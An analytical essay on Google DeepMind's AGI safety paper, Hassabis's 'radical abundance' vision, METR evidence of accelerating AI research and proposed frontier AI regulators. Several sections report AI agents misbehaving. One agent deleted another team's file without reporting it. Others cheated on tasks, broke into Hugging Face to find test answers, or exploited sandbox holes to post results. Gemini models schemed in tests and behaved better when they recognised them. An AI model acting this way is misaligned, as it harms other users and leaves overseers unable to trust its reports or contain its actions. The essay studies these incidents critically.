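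The 2025 safety paper concludes that decisions to forgo such benefits "require significant evidence and careful consideration". This is hard to reconcile with the evidence dilemma, because if conclusive evidence of severe harm comes too late, a rule that demands significant evidence before giving up benefits will tend to favour carrying on. The paper can avoid a contradiction as long as safeguards require little sacrifice, since a company can then have both the safeguards and the benefits. It offers much less guidance on what to do if the only effective safeguard is a long delay.

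A delay would also have to involve other companies. Shah and colleagues cover technical work and leave governance to others, but they call governance "equally if not more important" because an attacker who finds one company's model well protected can switch to a competitor's. Hassabis has since called for a standards body.

### What critics said in April 2025

TechCrunch quoted three sceptical researchers in *DeepMind's 145-page paper on AGI safety may not convince skeptics* (2025). Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute thought AGI was too poorly defined to evaluate scientifically. But the paper's plan depends less on that definition than her objection implies, because its safeguards respond to particular abilities, such as helping an amateur make a pathogen, which a model can have without being an AGI. Her objection would have been stronger against the term "severe harm", which determines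 what the plan applies to.

Matthew Guzdial of the University of Alberta said nobody had seen evidence that recursive improvement works. This was reasonable at the time, and the paper claimed only that recursive improvement was plausible. The evidence dilemma is about whether to wait for such evidence.

Sandra Wachter of Oxford was more worried about models learning from other models' errors on the internet. That may well be a bigger problem day to day, but developers can observe and correct it as it grows, so it's no reason to ignore a harm they can't correct.

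### The assumptions in late 2026

Later evidence counts against Guzdial's objection. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published an investigation of Anthropic in November 2026, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to the summary by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

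Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took a doubling in speed as moderate evidence for an accelerating loop, though it doesn't show that λ/β is above 1. He argued that it counts against the view that a shortage of computing power would cancel out any gain in research labour, but that the shortage could still limit progress later. He thought it "could go either way". He also expected full automation to make progress two to three times faster, even if it never accelerated further, and he doubted that people could cope with that.

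METR's broader tests also suggest rapid progress. METR rates a task by how long it takes people, and in its original results the tasks that leading models could complete doubled in length every four months, or eightfold a year. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added much longer tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the task lengths could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

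AI's performance at work looks less impressive. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. This is a good reason not to treat METR's task lengths as a description of how AI performs at work, although AI could still be speeding up research through many shorter tasks.

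The hope that AI will speed up safety research as much as capabilities research looks less well founded. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing evaluations is a large part of safety work. If AI mainly speeds up work that a computer can check, it may help capabilities research more, an imbalance Shah and colleagues left for later.

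The continuity assumption has had a harder test. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined how well OpenAI's models predict a fixed sample of the company's code. The error measure had been falling by about 0.022 a year, but from February 2026 it fell by 0.156 a year, seven times faster. The assumption allows abrupt changes over calendar time, so this acceleration would violate it only if inputs had not risen to match.

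A forum user offered an ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform* (2026): OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the inputs jumped too. Broader capability indexes don't show the same break, as Techkoll reported in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The assumption still holds, but that may not reassure a safety team that has to react within months.

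The reasons for deferring goal drift have weakened more. Shah and colleagues cited ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI, but OpenAI's o3 had already scored 87.5% on the first version in December 2024, using a lot of computing power. They also argued that current architectures can't do much step-by-step reasoning. Models partly get round this by writing out intermediate steps and reading them back, and the tasks they can complete have kept getting longer. None of this shows that goals actually drift, but models' limited abilities are no longer a good reason to put the problem off. Shah and colleagues themselves recommended watching for this change.

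Superintelligence may also be close. According to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, a naive extrapolation from METR's Anthropic findings puts it less than a year away. Such extrapolations often fail, but a plan that puts off dealing with a danger until the evidence improves works only if that evidence arrives some time before the danger does.

### How Google's own models behave

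In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Each model works through 25 scenarios, with five repeats of each variant, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

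Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8%. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%, the worst result of the 20 models tested. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places. Gray Swan also found that attackers broke Neon's safeguards against chemical-weapons requests in 5.7% of attempts, compared with 1.4% for Astra.

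Shah and colleagues call this kind of cheating specification gaming, one of the three ingredients of deceptive alignment. Deleting a colleague's file is far from severe harm, but such cheating is sometimes more serious. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were looking for the answers to a security test, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

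Google's models did better on tests aimed more directly at sabotage. In *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, Gemini models misbehaved in about 2% to 3% of simulated scenarios, and in up to 8% under a more aggressive tester. Gemini 3 models showed more scheming-related reasoning than Gemini 2.5 models. The models sometimes identified the scenarios as tests and usually behaved better when they did, so the true rates could be higher.

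The paper called specification gaming hard to avoid, but Astra's 0.8% suggests that developers can avoid much of it. Google knew about the problem and published a plan for it, yet two of its competitors have so far done better at preventing it.

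## Radical abundance and the conditions Hassabis sets on it

Hassabis calls the good outcome "radical abundance", a future in which AGI has removed scarcity of energy, medicine and materials, and he usually attaches a condition to it. In *Top Google exec says AI will rival humans in just 5 years*, Burleigh (2025) reported that Hassabis told WIRED in 2025 that "if everything goes well", we "should be in an era of radical abundance, a kind of golden era". "If that all happens", he added, people would travel to the stars and colonise the galaxy, starting in 2030. Burleigh's headline omitted both conditions and gave 2030 as the year we'll "colonize the galaxy", when Hassabis had given it only as the starting date.

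Hassabis's statement is conditional, so even someone who expects AGI to end in disaster could accept all of it. It would become a forecast only if he also gave the probability that everything goes well. He won't give one, just as he won't put the risk more precisely than "non-zero".

### What he means by it

Hassabis was using the phrase by November 2022, when he told TIME that a world of radical abundance should have "less room for inequality". He explained the idea most fully in an April 2025 interview with Perrigo (2025), *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*. He said that if AI helped scientists master fusion, better batteries and superconductors, energy would cost almost nothing. Desalination plants could then supply water anywhere, and rocket fuel could come from splitting seawater into hydrogen and oxygen. Cheap rocket fuel would make asteroid mining possible,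 though he thought the infrastructure would take decades. People would then no longer live in a "zero-sum" world, where one person's gain in resources is another's loss.

Hassabis's dates are loose. In February 2026 he said a "new golden era of discovery" was 10 to 15 years away, according to *Google's Nobel-winning AI leader sees a 'renaissance' ahead* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At Stanford in May he gave 10, 20 or 30 years as the time frame for using the resources of the solar system. His July 2026 essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, is more cautiously worded than his earlier claim. He wrote that resources "could even" stop limiting human progress, whereas in 2025 he had used "should".

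He also often compares AGI with the Industrial Revolution. He told the Guardian in 2025 that AI's effect would be ten times bigger and "maybe 10 times faster" (reported in Crouse 2025, *AI Will Be '10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution'*). On a 2026 podcast he said the change would take "a decade instead of a century" (The Decoder, *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*). Ten times the change in a tenth of the time would be a hundred times the rate.

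It's less clear what would be ten times larger. If the Industrial Revolution doubled average income over a century, income grew by 0.7% a year. Ten times that change in a decade could mean ten doublings, which would make people 1,024 times richer and require growth of 100% a year. It could also mean ten times the added income, which would make them 11 times richer and require growth of 27% a year. No large economy has sustained even 27% for a decade. Because the slogan could mean either, it works better as a call to prepare than as an economic forecast.

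### The argument and its first step

Put together from his interviews, the case for abundance has five premises:

1. AGI solves "root-node problems", such as disease and energy, whose solutions unlock many others.
2. Solving them ends scarcity.
3. People share the gains widely.
4. People stop treating life as a zero-sum contest.
5. Developers contain the technical risks.

The full vision needs all five conditions to hold, which can be doubtful even if each one is likely. To use invented numbers, if each condition had an 80% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance of all five holding would be 33%. At 95% each, it would be 77%.

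AlphaFold is the best evidence that AI can solve a root-node problem. Biologists had found about 150,000 protein structures in some 50 years of laboratory work. AlphaFold predicted around 200 million, taking seconds for each, and Hassabis told McDowell's Stanford audience that three million researchers in 190 countries use the predictions. Groups working on neglected tropical diseases can start with a structure and go straight to looking for a drug.

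But AlphaFold isn't AGI. TIME called it "almost hopelessly narrow" by the standards of the field because it can't carry out its own research. Protein folding also suited AI unusually well, with a clear goal and a public archive of about 150,000 solved examples. Fusion researchers have no comparable archive of working reactors. Hassabis conceded part of this at Davos in January 2026, in a conversation with Amodei published by the World Economic Forum. He said coding and mathematics are easier to automate because a computer can check the answer, while a new compound may need a physical experiment, which takes longer.

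Isomorphic Labs, the drug company he runs, is the test of whether protein structures lead to medicines. In July 2025 a Fortune headline described it as "gearing up for its first human trials". Seven months later its cancer drugs were still in preclinical work, and Lichtenberg reported that the company hoped to begin clinical trials by the end of 2026. Such delays are common in drug development, but this one means the evidence so far is for faster biology and not yet for cures.

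Hassabis thinks computer simulation could make drug discovery 1,000 times more efficient. If discovery takes five years and human trials take seven, a thousandfold speed-up would cut discovery to about two days, but patients would still wait seven years for the trials. More efficient discovery could also help by letting companies try many more candidates and bring better ones to trial. Hassabis is impatient with the progress so far. He said at Stanford that "there should be 20 AlphaFolds" and that the industry should stop talking about curing cancer and "actually cure cancer".

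### Scarcity, sharing and power

Solving the physics of fusion wouldn't make electricity free. Fuel is already a small part of the cost of nuclear power, and most of the money goes on building and running the plant. Desalinated water needs pipes as well as energy. AGI might also make construction much cheaper, but that is a further step that probably needs capable robots.

Some things would remain scarce. Perrigo pointed out that land is finite and that somebody would still get rich from mining the asteroids. Hassabis replied that he meant a world that isn't zero-sum "at least from a resource perspective". Narrowing the claim this way is sensible but concedes a lot, because a family with free power and water could still be unable to afford a house near work.

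The sociologist James Hughes has argued more generally that abundance brings a struggle over distribution. Perrigo pressed Hassabis on this, suggesting that sharing the wealth would take a major political revolution. "I haven't spent a lot of my time personally on this," Hassabis said, though he thought he probably should. Perrigo then argued that citizens won democracy partly because they could threaten to withhold their labour, which means little once machines do the work. Hassabis answered that perhaps something better than democracy would evolve. This is a weak answer to a serious objection, because people with no bargaining power may get no say in what evolves.

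Hassabis has since talked about distribution more often, mostly to say that others should work on it. At Davos he suggested there might be ways to share the new wealth more fairly, but added, "I don't know if we have the right institutions to do that." He expects fairly normal job disruption for about five years and "uncharted territory" after AGI. At Stanford he said it would be wrong for only a few companies or nations to benefit. His most concrete idea was that Isomorphic could earn money from treating diseases of rich countries and then cure diseases of poor countries without needing a return.

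AlphaFold gives Hassabis some credibility here. Google could have kept the protein structures proprietary, but he gave them away. He had good reasons to do so that don't carry over to AGI. Academics had produced the training data, and no single company could have used all the results. Google charges for its best Gemini models, which cost far more to build and run than AlphaFold did.

The hope that people will leave zero-sum thinking behind is harder still to defend. Hassabis replies that scarcity is "a major source of conflict", so removing it should remove much of the conflict. When Perrigo asked about the conflict that would remain, Hassabis said people would "probably" still want power and that politics would have to deal with it. The AI race is an awkward example for him because its leading companies are among the richest organisations ever, yet he calls their rivalry probably "the most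 ferocious competitive environment" there has ever been.

### "Time and space"

Hassabis is most confident about the technical risks, where many of his critics are least confident. At Davos he called them "a very tractable problem if we have the time and space". In the July essay he makes the condition stricter, saying he is confident that people can deal with the risks, but "only if we give ourselves the time and space" to get the next step right. In the next sentence, he says that the field and society "aren't doing that."

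Taken literally, this sentence is the most worrying thing he has written. Abundance depends on containing the technical risks, he is confident of containing them only if there is time to do it, and he thinks the world isn't taking that time. He doesn't conclude that disaster is likely, because he believes governments and companies can still change course, but quotations of his optimism should include the sentence too.

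Hassabis has never said how much time would be enough. At Davos he wanted a "slightly slower pace", but the CERN-like research facility he imagined might have delayed AGI by ten years. Without a figure, or at least a list of problems to solve first, nobody can tell when his condition has been met.

### The standards body

As a remedy, he proposes a US standards body for frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. He bases the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission.

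The body would set benchmarks, and any model above certain scores would count as frontier, regardless of its country of origin or whether it was released openly. Developers would at first submit these models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, and for signs of deception or attempts to bypass safeguards. Once the tests proved "effective and robust", models would have to pass them before being released in the US. If the situation became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories. Semafor described this as potentially a "mandated pause", which is stronger than anything in the essay.

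Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the body running before the end of 2026, with a majority of independent members on its board (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*). He warned that within 18 months, open-source models that no government controls could have dangerous hacking abilities and even more dangerous biological ones. He had spent months briefing the Trump administration and rival laboratories. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Elon Musk all praised the plan (Kahn 2026, *A FINRA for AI?*). Within days, Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering a very similar plan.

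Hassabis's essay was also close to company policy. Thomas (2026) reports in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that Google had published its own FINRA-style proposal in June. So although Hassabis signed the essay personally, it is better evidence of what Google wants than most of his statements are.

Amodei wants something tougher, which he compares to the Federal Aviation Administration, a government agency that can ground aircraft. In June 2026 he wrote that the release of a model that fails high safety standards should be "blocked or reversed" (Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026)). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) noted that Amodei's agency would have that power from its first day, whereas Hassabis's body would have to earn it.

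Thomas gives the best argument for Hassabis's version. A US president can now dismiss the heads of supposedly independent agencies, so a private board may be harder to pressure than a federal regulator. It could also pay engineers around $1 million a year, which Congress won't do for civil servants. But Thomas thinks the plan needs a law to back it, and he found enforcement its least developed part, with nobody assigned to check compliance or punish violations.

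The critics mostly worry about who pays. Kahn cites a consultancy's analysis of FINRA's power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted", which found that FINRA labelled none in the first year, although at least 13 deserved it. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare industry funding to that of the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the companies whose debt they rated. They would let AI companies pay for shared testing equipment but not for writing the standards. Yoshua Bengio accepted the pragmatic case for starting voluntarily, but said in Kahn's piece that the scheme needs "a clear and precise roadmap" to becoming mandatory.

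Others fear that big companies would use the rules to keep out small ones. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"* argues that Hassabis avoids this criticism by exempting models below the frontier. The exemption protects a start-up with a modest model, but a start-up about to catch up with Google would then face tests developed in consultation with Google.

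The timing of the review may be a bigger problem, because it happens just before release and some of the danger comes earlier. In July, OpenAI described an unreleased model that spent an hour finding and exploiting holes in its sandbox so it could post a result online. A test 30 days before release would have come too late to prevent that. Nguyen and colleagues and Thomas would all extend oversight to models that companies use only internally. A 30-day review also doesn't give anyone much "time and space", since a laboratory can train its next model while it waits. Only the slowdown power would do that, and Hassabis mentions it in only part of a sentence and doesn't say what would trigger it.

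### Congress in December 2026

US lawmakers moved more slowly than Hassabis had hoped, and they took a different direction. By mid-September, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, but the full House had voted on none of them, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). That month the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation joined a coalition that urged senators to let the government, "not AI companies", set binding standards (ARI, 2026).

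On 4 December, Congress was considering three serious frontier AI bills. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, and the FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. All three bills are closer to Amodei's agency than to Hassabis's industry-funded body.

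In July, the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act wanted uniform national rules to avoid differing state laws (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). The revised version leaves stronger state laws in place. The White House's AI task force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, so the administration may get some independent checking before Congress does.

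### Running in the race he deplores

Hassabis says the race is dangerous, but he has spent years helping Google try to win it. At Davos he wished for a slower pace, yet in the same conversation he spoke proudly of bringing a start-up's intensity back to Google's AI work and of getting used to shipping models "more and more quickly".

He explains the problem as a prisoners' dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, even though both would do better if they both cooperated. The numbers below are made up, and a higher number means a better result for your own laboratory.

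| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You are careful | 3 | 1 |
| You rush | 4 | 2 |

Rushing gains you a point in either column. Both laboratories therefore rush and get 2 each, when they could have had 3.

At Davos, Bloomberg's Emily Chang asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if every other big AI company agreed to one. "I think so," he said. Robert Wright, whose newsletter essay appears in *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), called this "a pretty easy thing to say", because nobody expects the others to agree. Hassabis added that a pause is "no use unless the whole world agrees" on at least minimum standards.

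Wright is right that Hassabis risked nothing by giving this answer, but the answer is still informative. In the table, a laboratory gains by rushing even when its rival is careful. If Hassabis would really stop once the others did, he prefers a joint pause to winning, so his payoff for the pause, shown as 3, should be higher than his payoff for winning, shown as 4. If every laboratory shared that preference, each would mainly need proof that the others had stopped, which a voluntary body could provide. If even one preferred to win, only penalties would work. Hassabis calls the situation a prisoners' dilemma, which makes the voluntary first stage of his own plan look too weak.

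Voluntary promises can be dropped. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, Hassabis obtained a commitment that the lab's AI would never be used for military or weapons purposes. Perrigo reported that Google has since abandoned that commitment and sells services that include DeepMind's AI to the US and Israeli militaries.

Hassabis denied that he had compromised. He told Perrigo that the world had become more dangerous and that nobody could assume democratic values would win. He also said that openly available models had made much of the technology a commodity anyway. He described helping with cyber defence and biosecurity as a "moral duty" because, he said, DeepMind was the best in the world at them.

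These are respectable reasons for defensive work, but the old pledge also ruled out every other military use of DeepMind's AI. The company now weighs benefits against harms instead. That is a change, although he also said, "Nothing's changed about our principles," because the company still requires benefits to substantially outweigh harms. A promise that gives way when the world gets more dangerous is not much use as a safeguard, and a promise to slow down would face the same pressures.

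Hassabis defends staying at the frontier mostly by implication. He told Levin at Stanford that DeepMind is an important actor but "only one actor", that he had been "building influence" for years, and that the leading laboratories should inform regulation because they see what is happening "at the coalface". On this view, a cautious person who left the race would lose that influence without stopping the race.

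The reception of his July plan gives this some support, because few outsiders could have won over Altman, Musk and the White House in a week. But every laboratory that thinks it is more careful than its rivals can make the same argument, and if they all act on it, the race continues. At Davos, Amodei said he too would prefer Hassabis's longer timeline but couldn't slow down because of geopolitical rivals. Hassabis agreed that more time "would be better for the world". The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist, replied that the two of them could do something about that.

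Hassabis could make his answer to Chang more convincing by publishing the terms on which Google DeepMind would stop: which rivals would have to join, how anyone would check, and what test result would trigger a stop. Since August, that decision has no longer been his alone, because Kavukcuoglu now runs the laboratory.
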